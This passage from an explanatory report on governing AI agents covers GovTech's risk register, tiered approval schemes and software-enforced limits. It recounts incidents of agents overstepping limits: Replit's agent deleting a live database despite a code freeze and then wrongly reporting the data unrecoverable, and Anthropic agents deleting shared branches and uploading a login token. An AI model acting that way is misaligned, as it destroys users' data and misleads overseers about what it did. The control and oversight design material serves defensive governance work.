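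Oddly, a catastrophic but unlikely risk (impact 5, likelihood 2) counts as relevant in the sample for the aggressive start-up but not in the one for the moderate online shop. Any organisation that uses the moderate rule should probably add the exception for an impact of 5.

### The coding agent

The second example, Vibe Coder, is riskier. People with no programming experience describe a simple web app, and Vibe Coder writes and runs the code, shows them a preview, and puts the app in a staging environment, a test area that real customers don't use. It can plan, choose tools, converse, search the web, run code, manage files and data, and change system settings. Khoo and colleagues count 48 applicable risks and 25 relevant ones. They don't list the 25. They say Vibe Coder needs many more controls than Researcher, but not how many.

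Vibe Coder has the longer list because it has more capabilities and because its company is more cautious, setting the thresholds for both impact and likelihood at 3. A risk that scored 3 on both would therefore need controls in Vibe Coder but not in Researcher.

Khoo and colleagues examine one of the 25 risks in detail, that the agent overwrites or deletes database tables or files. They score its likelihood at 4 because Replit's coding tool did this in 2025, though they call such failures relatively rare and hard to reproduce. They score its impact at 3 because losing the app's files would seriously damage the system, even though the app never leaves the test area.

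That impact score is exactly on the threshold, and someone could reasonably disagree with it. On GovTech's financial scale, losing a test copy of a simple web app might be a loss of less than $10,000, which scores 2. The risk would then fall below the threshold. Controls such as human approval for destructive changes (level 1) and keeping old versions so that people can recover deleted data (level 0) would be dropped too, unless another relevant risk required them. But the recovery control costs little, and few people would want a coding agent without it. It makes sense to keep such a safeguard despite a low score when the failure it protects against has already happened elsewhere.

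### How specific are the 88 controls?

GovTech says a good control should make clear who must do what, to what, and by when, and should be easy to validate. The register's controls vary a great deal in how well they meet these criteria.

CTRL-0069 is a concrete level 0 control. It requires agents' code to run in "isolated compute environments with network access blocked by default". An engineer can build this, and a tester can check it by having the agent's code try to contact an outside server. The team still has to decide who may lift the block when the code needs to download something, and what record to keep. CTRL-0074 is also concrete. It requires a scan for known vulnerabilities and blocks code with any rated High or Critical. Those ratings come from a public scoring system, so two teams would block much the same code.

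CTRL-0006 is much weaker. It reads "Require human approval before executing high-impact actions", the same instruction that produced three different safeguards in the earlier example of finance, engineering and support. LatticeFlow, an AI assessment company, publishes a copy of the register, *GovTech / Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, with longer guidance for each control. For CTRL-0006, the guidance lists payments, deleted data, external messages and system settings as examples. It also calls for a log, a gate that the agent can't bypass, and an approval screen that shows what will happen and why. This helps a good deal, but the guidance gives no amounts, so the support manager could still argue that a EUR 50 refund is not high-impact.

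CTRL-0006 is level 1, so teams may adapt it. CTRL-0042 is nearly the same but is level 0. It requires human confirmation before "high-impact or irreversible tool actions", and a team can't really adopt that "as is", because it first has to decide what "high-impact" means. CTRL-0042 also belongs to a different risk from CTRL-0006, the risk that an agent picks the wrong tool, so it can apply to Vibe Coder but not to Researcher, which has only a search tool. Whether human approval is compulsory therefore depends partly on how many tools an agent can choose from, which has little to do with how much harm its actions could cause.

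None of the 88 one-line controls contains a numerical limit, though several call for one, such as a cap on how many queries an agent sends at once. This is understandable because the register is for hospitals, banks and start-ups alike, and GovTech expects each organisation's governance team to fill in the details. It gives two versions of CTRL-0006 as examples. In a company that uses the messaging service Slack, a manager approves any transaction above $1,000 or any change to more than 100 records, and a director approves transactions above $10,000. In a financial firm, two people approve every transaction, and those above $50,000 also need confirmation by text message.

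The first organisation would process a $600 payment automatically and send a notification, while the second would require two signatures. The same line in the register still leads to very different safeguards, but each organisation has written down a number that its teams share and an auditor can question. GovTech doesn't explain how it arrived at $1,000 or $50,000, so other organisations shouldn't copy these figures as if they were tested.

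GovTech expects a large organisation to spend six to twelve months adapting the framework, including trials on two or three systems. A company with one purchasing agent would do better to pick the few risks that apply and rewrite the controls for them straight away.

### Errors in the paper and the register

The risk counts in the worked examples don't match the register. Adding the risks attached to each agent's capabilities to the 18 that apply to every agent gives 28 for Researcher (not 38) and 37 for Vibe Coder (not 48). The register has only 46 risks in total, so 48 can't be right.

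The main text also lists Researcher's ten relevant risks by number, but the list doesn't match the appendix. The list includes RISK-009, on untrusted text in the agent's instructions, which the appendix marks as not relevant, and leaves out RISK-007, on unchecked tool inputs, which the appendix marks as relevant. Three more of the listed risks belong to capabilities Researcher doesn't have, including computer use. Two others, RISK-053 and RISK-054, don't exist.

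An older, longer register probably explains most of this. Khoo and colleagues say that Vibe Coder has twice as many capability risks as Researcher. If *b* is the number of risks common to all agents and *c* is the number from Researcher's capabilities, then

b + c = 38

b + 2c = 48

which gives *c* = 10 and *b* = 28. Researcher does have 10 capability risks in the current register, but there are now only 18 common ones. Removing ten risks from the front of the list would also lower each later number by ten. RISK-034, 035, 036 and 038 in the text would become RISK-024, 025, 026 and 028, which are exactly the four content risks that the appendix marks as relevant. The disagreement over RISK-007 and RISK-009 may then be a single judgement under an old number and a new one. This is an inference, and Khoo and colleagues repeated the same figures and risk numbers in the later version for a 2026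 conference on safe and ethical AI.

The appendix also has smaller errors. It scores RISK-018 (missing records of an agent's decisions) twice, with different impacts, and never scores RISK-014 (agents reinforcing each other's errors in a loop). Researcher uses several agents, so RISK-014 should have been considered.

The register lists many controls one risk too early, in both the paper's appendix and LatticeFlow's copy, and this error could do more harm. The control for toxic output appears under choosing the wrong tool, the control for unqualified advice under toxic output, and the control for controversial topics under unqualified advice. Least privilege appears under feedback loops instead of excessive permissions.

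Researcher's 17 controls, for example, include a limit on computer use, which the agent can't do, and a filter for requests to reproduce copyrighted material, although the appendix marks that risk as not relevant. They don't include the filter for toxic output or the methods for reducing made-up content, even though both risks are relevant. A team that only counted the controls would miss these mismatches, because 17 is a plausible total.

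Following the links mechanically would work less well for the earlier purchasing agent. The register contains a clearly relevant control, CTRL-0056, which requires a user's explicit confirmation before any business transaction. But it lists that control under the risk of inaccurate promises in official communications. A company that relied on the links would miss it if its agent sends orders but makes no official statements.

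Khoo and colleagues call the register preliminary, and a careful reader would catch many of these errors. Still, organisations adopt a register partly so that developers don't have to think through every risk themselves. Before using this one, a governance team should check whether each control would reduce the risk it is paired with. Checking all 46 risks would take perhaps a day.

### Comparison with other frameworks

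Khoo and colleagues compare their framework with three others. Dimensional governance, which Zeynep Engin and David Hand proposed in 2025, tracks an AI system's authority, autonomy and accountability, and tightens oversight as the system crosses thresholds. Khoo and colleagues consider it better suited to policymakers but say it offers few concrete controls. An OWASP guide to agentic threats, separate from the Top 10 described earlier, starts from the ways attackers could get in. Khoo and colleagues rate the guide about as prescriptive as their own framework and more useful for security engineers, but say it gives less guidance on how an organisation should run the process. Under Google's security principles, agents should have a human controller, limited powers and observable actions, but the principles include few ready-made tests.

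The people who gave these ratings were comparing their own work with its alternatives, although the ratings seem fair. GovTech Singapore's *Comparison to other frameworks* recommends combining the approaches by using ARC to decide which risks deserve attention and OWASP's material to work out how an attacker would exploit them.

None of the four frameworks had a formal empirical evaluation when the paper came out, according to the same comparison. So nobody had shown that teams using ARC choose better controls, or that agents with those controls cause less harm.

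### Use and tests so far

GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* describes how GovTech applied an earlier version of the framework to a fact-checker its staff built. The system's six agents split a text into claims and check them against the web and an internal knowledge base. GovTech scored 35 risks and kept six, four of which concern prompt injection. Deleting data got the lowest possible score because the agents can only read the database. After choosing controls, the team still saw three risks: sophisticated prompt injection, false information that spreads from one step to the next, and poor judgement about which sources to trust. It planned to monitor the system for unusual activity, collect users' feedback, and start with small trials in which subject experts check the answers.

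This is a sensible assessment of a realistic system, and its treatment of residual risk is more useful than anything in the two invented examples. But GovTech doesn't report whether the controls later stopped any attacks or whether a risk with a low score caused trouble.

*ARCvisor* (Foo, Khoo and Lee, 2025) describes a tool that automates much of the process. A user fills in a form or links to the agent's code, and a language model suggests the agent's capabilities and a score for each risk, with a reason. The user can correct these suggestions before the tool recommends controls. In a small trial, staff from governance and engineering teams used the tool on real agents that their organisation was considering. They rated its usability at 4.8 out of 5 and its accuracy at 4.4, and all said it cut assessment time by more than half.

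Saving time matters because teams are more likely to skip a slow process. The accuracy figure is weaker evidence because it measures whether participants thought the suggestions were right, and the paper doesn't give the number of participants. One participant said the tool had missed a capability. This is a serious error because the assessment then omits every risk attached to that capability. If the tool overlooked Vibe Coder's access to files and data, for example, the assessment would leave out four risks, including the deletion of the database.

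The framework has also had some influence on policy. Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI* notes that IMDA's national framework refers readers to ARC for sample controls. LatticeFlow has added the register to its catalogue, which has a place for pass-or-fail tests of each framework's controls, but it has not yet linked any tests to ARC's.

Foo and colleagues didn't report whether two people assessing the same agent would give it the same scores, though the number of controls depends heavily on those scores. A deployer can check this by asking two people to score one agent separately before either sees the model's suggestions. They would then need to discuss only the risks where their scores fall on different sides of the threshold. For Researcher, a one-point difference could cause such a disagreement on just five risks, which two people could settle in an afternoon.

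## Deciding how much an agent may do without approval

A deployer still has to decide which of an agent's actions need a person's approval. Setting one rule for the whole agent is quicker, but most agents take both harmless and serious actions. The purchasing agent, for instance, searches catalogues and also commits the company to contracts. If everything it does needs approval, a manager has to approve catalogue searches, and if nothing does, contracts reach the vendor before anyone at the company has reviewed them.

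Sorting actions makes more sense than sorting agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes a similar view, that the thing to govern is the authority an agent holds when it acts. The same agent can then have a lot of freedom for one action and none for the next.

### Three questions about each action

Dayos, a Singapore company that automates office work, replaced its own IT ticketing software with an AI agent. According to a case study in IMDA's framework, Dayos first scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

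Serious actions are often hard to reverse, but not always. Nobody can unsend an email telling an employee that their ticket is closed, but sending it by mistake does little harm. Switching off the mail server for an hour is easy to reverse but would disrupt everyone. A rule based only on reversibility would require approval for the email but not for the shutdown. A company should require approval for serious actions and let trivial ones through, whether or not it could undo them.

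Irreversible actions may be fairly rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by agents built on the company's models and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If only those actions needed approval, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would need it for about eight of them. But almost half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version of a file. An agent that answers customers' emails takes an irreversible action each time it sends a reply. A model also classified each call separately, so the figure could miss harm that builds up over several calls.

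The third question matters because some actions are only useful if they happen immediately. An agent that blocks suspicious logins can't wait twenty minutes for an engineer, because by then the intruder would already be inside. The deployer could let the agent act alone but limit each block to an hour, so that a mistaken one does less harm. If a serious action can't be limited like this and nobody has time to review it, the agent shouldn't be able to take it.

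### Dayos's three tiers

Dayos used the scores to put each type of ticket in one of three tiers:

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, questions about status | Resolve the ticket with the user, with no engineer involved |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to bookkeeping categories, failed connections between systems | Find the cause and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
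| 3: high severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Releases to live systems, security changes, permission modifications | Nothing |

In tier 1, the agent proposes a solution and the user confirms it or objects. The agent also records its reasoning and a confidence score, and a reviewer audits a selection of these records biweekly.

Suppose that 1,000 tickets arrive each week and each review takes five minutes (an assumption, since the case study has no review times). Engineers would spend 25 hours reviewing the 300 tickets in tier 2, or 75 hours if they also reviewed the 600 automated tickets in tier 1. People handle the other 100 tickets themselves in both cases. One engineer reviewing for 40 hours a week could keep up with tier 2 alone, but would fall 420 tickets further behind each week if tier 1 needed review too.

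Audits take much less time but catch far fewer mistakes. A reviewer can read 30 of the 600 automated tickets in two and a half hours. If the agent got six of the 600 wrong, a random sample of 30 has only about a 27% chance of including one. If it got 60 wrong, the chance is about 96%. So the audits can reveal a common fault but will probably miss an isolated one, which is acceptable only if isolated mistakes in tier 1 are harmless.

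Some middle-tier actions can run without individual approval. Hydari and colleagues sort actions into green, yellow and red. Green actions, such as routing support tickets, run freely, and red ones, such as writing to a live database, need a person's authorisation by default. Yellow actions, such as the scheduled payments described earlier, run freely only within registered limits. If half of Dayos's tier 2 tickets fell within such limits, review time would drop from 25 hours to 12.5.

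### Access requests and permission modifications

Dayos puts "access requests" in its lowest tier and "permission modifications" in its highest. But granting someone access usually means modifying their permissions, so the same ticket could fit either description. Two engineers with only the tier names could build very different agents, one that opens shared folders for anyone who asks and one that refuses to open any.

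Dayos may well have a more precise definition internally. A workable one might look like this:

- **Tier 1:** adding a named employee to an existing group that their job entitles them to join, if the group has no access to personal, financial or security data. The access expires after 30 days.
- **Tier 2:** adding an employee to a group that does have access to such data. The person responsible for the data approves it.
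- **Tier 3:** changing what a group may do, creating an administrator, or granting access outside the employee's role.

Software should check the employee's role against staff records, because anyone can claim in a ticket to be an accountant. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, warn that teams bury decisions like these in prompts and tool settings. They want teams to write the decisions down as requirements and to set out the agent's authority in graduated tiers.

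The definition also has to deal with time. Suppose a contractor asks for the finance folder, and the agent opens one that includes everyone's salary. The contractor confirms that the ticket is resolved and has no particular reason to complain. The IT department can withdraw the access as soon as it notices, but by then the contractor may have copied the file. For the purpose of choosing a tier, an action is reversible only if

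d + u < h

where d is the time until somebody notices the mistake, u is the time it takes to undo it, and h is the time until the harm is done. With salaries, h might be a few minutes. "Biweekly" can mean twice a week or every two weeks, so d could be anything up to two weeks even if the audit happens to include that ticket. A password reset has the same problem if an impostor requested it.

The case study reports that Dayos retired the old software in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. Both results come from replacing the software, and neither measures how often the agent made mistakes, such as opening the wrong folder. The case study gives no error rate, count of reversed actions, audit findings, or figure for how often engineers rejected the agent's proposals. It is useful as a design, but it can't establish that 60% was the right share to automate.

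### Levels for whole agents

Large organisations also need to decide how closely to examine each agent before deploying it. The pharmaceutical company MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, has 75,000 employees and sorts agents into five levels of agency. The level depends on what an agent can do, what data it uses and how closely people oversee it. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review, those in the middle go through an AI impact assessment, and those at the higher levels go to the company's systems architects, with testing where appropriate. For the highest levels, MSD requires software that enforces policy while the agent runs, which it was still building when IMDA published the case study.

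This saves reviewers from spending a month on a meeting summariser. But a level for the whole agent can't replace tiers for its actions, because an agent in the middle of MSD's scale may still have one or two tools that should require an engineer's approval every time. A single level also merges action space and autonomy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) puts them on separate five-level scales and uses "agency" to mean something close to action space. Laws can limit action space by restricting which data an agent may reach, or autonomy by reserving a decision for a person.

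MSD has a separate rule for agents that come with software it buys. By default, they can act only within their own vendor's product, which is a blunt limit but one that anyone can check. MSD set it because vendors may not have tested how their agents behave across several systems.

The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published a scale based on the user's role, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025):

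1. **Operator:** the user plans the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. **Collaborator:** both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time.
3. **Consultant:** the agent leads and asks for the user's advice.
4. **Approver:** the agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential.
5. **Observer:** the user can watch, or shut everything down.

Feng and colleagues take one research agent with fixed tools and describe how it would handle the same request at all five levels. They argue that autonomy is a design decision, so a more capable agent doesn't have to get more of it. They admit that an agent at the fourth level may struggle to recognise which actions are consequential. Sorting actions in advance avoids some of this difficulty, because software can then look up an action without relying on the agent's judgement.

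ExxonMobil applies the same separation to agents it has already deployed. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rates what a system can do and what it may do on separate five-point scales. One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could run the whole process alone (level 4), but the company keeps it at level 3, where a person approves consequential repairs, because a bad repair can corrupt other data that depends on it. Another system helps engineers with about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision (level 3), but it may only advise (level 2), because nobody can independently verify its conclusions and equipment of the wrong size can't be changed once it is down a well.

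The reasons are more useful than the levels, because another company could apply them to its own agents. But the reasons can conflict. Zheng, Dong and colleagues call the data repairs reversible but warn that they can introduce silent errors, and the company can't reverse an error until somebody notices it. The paper gives no incident figures for either system.

At OCBC, a Singaporean bank, agents draft memos on where private banking clients' wealth came from, but people make every decision about credit, risk and whether to accept the client. The agents work from tax submissions, property documents and company reports. Each agent has a narrow task and starts only when a set workflow triggers it, and people check the draft at several points.

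An agent that only drafts the memo on whether to accept a client can still influence the decision. If it leaves out a company the client owns, a reviewer who starts from the memo may never look for that company. Limiting the agent to drafting is less dangerous than letting it accept clients by itself, and it suits a bank that must be able to explain its decisions. But reviewers need the original documents as well as the memo.

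### Dimensional governance

An advisory agent can also gain authority without anyone granting it. *Towards Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) describes credit-scoring tools that were supposed to support decisions. As human reviewers increasingly deferred to the scores, the tools came to make the decisions in practice, though their official category stayed the same.

Engin and Hand designed dimensional governance to catch such shifts by continuously measuring authority (who makes the decisions), autonomy and accountability. One of its thresholds comes when people can no longer check every output and must rely on samples, as Dayos does in tier 1. Another comes when a system moves from informing decisions to making them. A hospital could watch for this second change by tracking how often doctors override a diagnostic tool.

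The obvious objection is that nobody knows how to measure an agent's authority. Suppose a company scores it from two figures, the share of cases the agent decides alone (60%) and the share of its proposals in the remaining cases that people accept unchanged (98%). The score is 0.79 if the figures have equal weight, but about 0.68 if the first gets 80% of the weight. If a score above 0.7 triggers tighter oversight, a team using equal weights would tighten its oversight and a team using the second weighting would not, even for the same agent.

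Engin and Hand acknowledge the difficulty, but reply that governments rely on constructed measures such as GDP and inflation, and that credit scoring also began crudely. This is a fair reply to the claim that authority is unmeasurable in principle, but it doesn't help a deployer this year, since economists had decades to agree on what goes into GDP. Engin and Hand also warn that changing thresholds too often would cause confusion. For now, instead of a combined score, a deployer can track a few simple figures for each type of action, such as how many actions the agent took alone, how many were changed by a person, and how many turned out to be wrong.

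### What too much control costs, and too little

Review takes time even when the reviewer finds no problems. Hydari and colleagues propose adding up the recurring costs of keeping an agent within bounds, including monitoring, escalation and delay, and dividing the total by the number of completed transactions. Under the earlier assumptions, reviewing tier 2 alone takes an average of 1.5 minutes per ticket across all 1,000 tickets, and reviewing both tiers takes 4.5 minutes. The wait for a review is often worse than the review. For example, an employee who needs a new password at six in the evening may not get one until the morning.

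People also find ways around slow controls. The software company Merge surveyed employees in July for *The 2026 state of enterprise AI governance*, and 28% said IT approval was so slow that they skipped asking for permission, while 57% said they would use AI more if IT gave them access faster. Thomson Reuters describes the same pressure in government agencies, where buying software takes a long time and consumer tools are available immediately. Dynamic Business reports a Gartner survey from early 2026 in which 88% of employees with company AI tools also used personal ones for work, mainly to save time.

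Few of these figures concern agents, but a survey commissioned by Microsoft found that 29% of employees had used unsanctioned agents for work. The respondents were data security professionals, so the figure may partly be an estimate of what their colleagues do.

Strict control is only one possible cause of unsanctioned AI use. HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* reports a survey of 1,020 workers in which 76% used their own AI tools for work, but 41% had received no tools, training or guidance from their employer. Workers in that 41% who used their own tools probably did so because their employer had given them none, and a faster approval process would not have helped them. The surveys also cover permission to use a tool rather than approval for each action an agent takes. Staff would plausibly abandon an agent that kept stopping for approval, but these surveys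 didn't test that. Merge and Microsoft also sell products to companies worried about unsanctioned use.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that, by default, the company's coding agent asks for approval before running commands or changing files, and that users who tire of this can switch off every prompt at once. The strictest setting can therefore lead users to choose the loosest one, which lets even destructive commands run unchecked.

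Anthropic also keeps an internal log of incidents in which agents overreached. One agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of code, another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database. A sensible scheme would place all of these actions above its lowest tier. Anthropic doesn't report how often such incidents happen, but even rare ones can justify requiring approval.

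A rough calculation can help with the cases in between. Reviewing an action is worthwhile if

p × L × c > r

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, L is the loss if it is, c is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and r is the cost of the review. Suppose a five-minute review costs EUR 5. If 1% of the agent's answers about ticket status are wrong and each wrong answer costs EUR 50 to sort out, a perfect reviewer would save EUR 0.50 per answer, so the reviews aren't worth doing. If 5% of its bookkeeping changes are wrong and each one costs EUR 2,000 to repair, a reviewer who catches 60% of them saves EUR 60 per change.

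The formula works badly for rare disasters. A one-in-a-million chance of losing EUR 1 million is an average loss of EUR 1, which is less than the cost of the review, but a small firm might not survive losing the full amount. Actions that carry this kind of risk need a gate or a hard limit, whatever the average loss. A team also can't know p before the agent has done any work, which is a good reason to start with more review than seems necessary.

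### Moving an action up or down

Engineers should give an agent more freedom one type of action at a time, based on its record with that type. If they check n proposals and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n, provided the cases are typical and they would have noticed an error. For 300 tickets without errors, that limit is about 1%. But if the 300 tickets were split evenly among three types of action, the limit for each type is about 3%. That may be good enough if a wrong mapping correction costs EUR 20 to fix, but not if it misstates the accounts.

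To let an agent act without approval, a company needs both a low error rate and a way to undo the errors that remain. ExxonMobil could give its data agent more freedom as its tools for reversing repairs improve, or return it to an advisory role if conditions change, without reassessing the agent's capabilities. Dayos would reconsider some of its tier 3 actions once safeguards such as real-time detection of unusual behaviour have worked in practice.

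Without a procedure, users change the tiers by habit. In Anthropic's data, newer users of its coding agent let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they hadn't just stopped paying attention. But switching off approvals for a whole session promotes every type of action at once, including types the agent has never tried.

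Other changes should move an action back towards review. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest level of autonomy an agent may have and that lapse if its model, tools or surroundings change. A company could apply the same rule to its tiers, so that 300 tickets handled without error by last year's model don't automatically count for the new one. An unusual action can also require approval even if others of its type don't. IMDA suggests requiring it when, for example, an agent picks a delivery route twice as long as the median.

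Hydari and colleagues would let software reduce an agent's autonomy automatically when warning signs cross a threshold. It makes sense to automate reductions but not increases, because an unnecessary increase could expose the salary file, while an unnecessary reduction wastes some of the engineers' time. A named person should approve every increase and record the reason.

Suppose an audit finds that the agent has given a contractor access to the wrong folder. Software could move all access requests to tier 2 that afternoon, while someone looks for the cause. If 100 of every 1,000 tickets are access requests, the extra review takes a little over eight hours, which the IT department can probably manage for a week or two.

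## Enforcing limits outside the model

Dayos doesn't let its IT agent release software to live systems. A company can set that limit by writing "never release software to a live system" in the agent's instructions, or by giving the agent a login that can't release software. The policy is the same either way, but the login still blocks a release when the model misreads a ticket.

### The same limit in a prompt and in software

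The model reads a prompt instruction along with the ticket, the earlier conversation and its tool results, then writes its next tool call. The call usually follows the instruction, but a long conversation, an ambiguous ticket or planted text can lead the model to request a release anyway, and the release tool will run it. With a system-level control, the model can make the same request, but the release system rejects the login and records the attempt.

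*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls a limit in a prompt a "Pretty Please" request and advises against relying on one where a hard mechanism is available. IMDA agrees, partly because users tend to define prompt safeguards inconsistently, whereas a company can set a system-level limit once for everyone. Including the limit in the prompt is still worthwhile, because the agent should then make fewer requests that the software has to refuse.

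In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested the effect of adding software checks to an airline customer service agent, using 50 tasks from a public benchmark. The agent had the airline's policy in its prompt, but its tools would carry out any well-formed request, including a forbidden cancellation. The researchers compared this setup with one that added four small checks, which read the booking database before each change. They ran every task five times. With a small model, GPT-4o mini, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. With a stronger model, GPT-5.2, it rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, although the researchers didn't repeat that test.

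Without the checks, 78% of the small model's failures left the wrong data in the database and produced no error message, so anyone reading the transcript would have seen a normal conversation. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agent handled this correctly in all 16 runs with the checks and in at most one of 16 without them. A firmer prompt would probably not have helped, because the model's mistake was accepting the false information.

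The checks varied widely in accuracy. The cancellation check blocked 161 calls, all correctly, but 40 of the 42 calls blocked by the baggage check were legitimate. On retail tasks, where the tools already refused forbidden changes, extra checks didn't improve results. Reddy and colleagues tested the checks on only one set of airline tasks and never tried a more forceful prompt, so better wording might have produced part of the gain. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested its own gates on the same benchmark and found no significant effect. A software check seems to help when it is accurate and the tool doesn't already enforce the same rule.

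### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor and founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent and posting about it. After a little over a week, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

According to Lemkin's posts, he had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent ran a command that deleted data from the live database anyway. When he asked why, it produced an apology that attributed the deletion to panic after some database queries came back empty. A language model can write a plausible account of almost anything, so the apology is weak evidence about the cause. The agent also reported that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin restored it with Replit's rollback feature.

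Lemkin's instruction was clear, and better wording might not have saved the data. The freeze existed only as text, so the agent could still run commands that changed the live database. Lemkin complained that Replit gave him no way to enforce a freeze. Replit also didn't separate the development database from the one used by the live app, so a mistake during development could affect real records.

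Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company had started to separate development and live databases automatically, was building staging environments, and was working on a planning mode that would let users discuss code with the agent without the agent changing it. He also pointed to the existing backups, which let users restore a project with one click.

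The database separation does the most to prevent a repeat. An agent whose login only works on the development copy can't wipe the live one, however badly it misunderstands its instructions. The planning mode would be a technical equivalent of Lemkin's freeze, and the backups limit the damage if everything else fails. But somebody still has to move finished changes from development to the live app, and a destructive database change could get through then if nobody examines it.

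### One tool call from proposal to log

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe software that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call. Suppose a bank's customer asks an agent to pay an electricity bill. Under their example policy for a banking agent, the payment goes through these steps:

1. **Proposal.** The model requests the payment tool and supplies a recipient, an amount and a declared purpose, such as paying a bill. No money has moved.
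2. **Identity.** The software establishes which agent is asking and in which session. It refuses if it has suspended that agent.
3. **Permission.** The tool must be in the catalogue, and the policy must allow the declared purpose. The agent must already hold permission to read the balance in this session, and the new permission must not complete a forbidden combination with those it already has.
4. **Parameters.** The recipient must appear in a trusted source, such as the customer's own request. If it appears only in a document that the agent read along the way, the software refuses.
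5. **Decision.** If every check passes, the software issues a signed permit for one payment, valid for 30 seconds. Otherwise it denies the request and gives the agent a reason.
6. **Execution.** A separate gateway checks the permit and passes the call to the payment system.
7. **Log.** The software records the agent, the permission it asked for, the decision and the reason.

This system only allows or denies. A bank would probably also want to escalate some payments, for instance by holding the first payment to a new recipient until the customer confirms it.

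The software creates each log record in the same step as the decision, so a programmer can't forget to log a refusal. Every permit also carries a signed reference to its record. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao measured each type of check at less than 0.2 milliseconds, far less than the seconds a model may take to write the request.

The system also keeps a trust score, *t*, for each agent. By default it starts at 0.8. A refused or abnormal action multiplies it by 0.7, and a normal one raises it to

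t + 0.01 × (1 − t)

The example policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for payments. One refusal lowers the agent's score to 0.56, which stops all its payments. The agent then needs 79 normal actions to get back above 0.8. This pause is sensible if somebody is attacking the agent, but a nuisance if the customer mistyped a name.

The software also needs a default for when a check crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the call go ahead so that bugs in their checks don't block legitimate work. Refusing is the safer default for a payment, while the choice hardly matters for a catalogue search.

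### Identities, permissions and isolated environments

If five agents share one login, the log shows what the login did but not which agent did it, and the company can't suspend one agent without stopping the other four. This is one reason IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity. The company should issue each identity from a central register, and the agent should be able to prove it cryptographically. The log should also show whether the agent was acting on its own or for a particular user. IMDA admits that current identity systems handle this poorly, because their designers had in mind individual people with fixed permissions, not agents that serve many users or start other agents.

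An agent that serves many users can easily give one of them too much. Suppose a personnel agent can read salaries and leave records. The payroll manager may see both, but a trainee may see only leave records. If the agent uses its own login for everybody, the trainee can get a colleague's salary by asking for it. The software should allow an action only if it falls within all three of these sets:

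agent's permissions ∩ user's permissions ∩ permissions the task needs

The manager can then look up salaries through the agent when a task requires them, and the trainee can't. If the agent has no permission to edit records, the manager can't change a salary through it, even though she can change it herself in the payroll system.

The same principle applies when one agent passes work to another. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's system, a supervising agent can pass on permission only for the same action on the same resource, with no more calls or time than it has itself. In controlled tests, the software rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session.

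An approved-tool list names the tools that an agent may call, and the software refuses everything else. This is safer than a list of forbidden tools, because it also blocks tools that nobody thought of when writing the list. IMDA recommends such a list for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The list should also limit how the agent uses each tool, so that a support agent might draft an email but not send it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls this the difference between access control, which covers the data an agent may read, and action control, which covers what it may do when it acts.

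An isolated environment, or sandbox, limits the damage an agent can do with the access it still has. A coding agent might get a copy of the project, a test database and no internet connection, so that its mistakes can damage only the copy or the test data. IMDA's guidance on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, warns against installing it on a work or personal device that holds sensitive data. It also recommends using several agents with narrow roles rather than one with unrestricted access.

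Stability Solutions, a blockchain company in IMDA's case studies, separates its agents' data in a similar way. Its 26 internal agents can see as much of the company's information as possible. Its public-facing agent, Howard, has a separate memory, and employees vet outside messages before Howard receives them. But the internal agents choose what goes into Howard's memory. A trade secret stays out only if they recognise it as one, so this separation is weaker than a fixed list of approved documents.

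### Terminal 3's payroll agent

Terminal 3, a data privacy company based in Hong Kong, combines most of these measures in an agent that runs its monthly payroll. The job covers salaries, government contributions, expense claims and account details, and ends with one large bank transfer. IMDA describes the controls in a case study.

Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues the agent a digital credential. It lists the employee records that the agent may use, the contribution rates, and the limits on expense claims. It sets a ceiling for the bank transfer, equal to the base salaries plus a margin. The credential covers one pay cycle, so the agent can't use November's credential to pay December's salaries. If the director doesn't issue a new one, the agent has no authority, which is a good default for a system that moves money.

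Suppose base salaries come to $400,000 and the director allows a margin of 5%, which makes the ceiling $420,000. If a faulty calculation adds $60,000 in expenses, the system blocks the transfer. If legitimate expenses come to $8,000 and the error adds another $10,000, the total is $418,000 and the transfer goes through. The limits on individual claims might catch the error, depending on how it arose. A smaller margin would catch more errors but would also block the payroll in months with a lot of travel.

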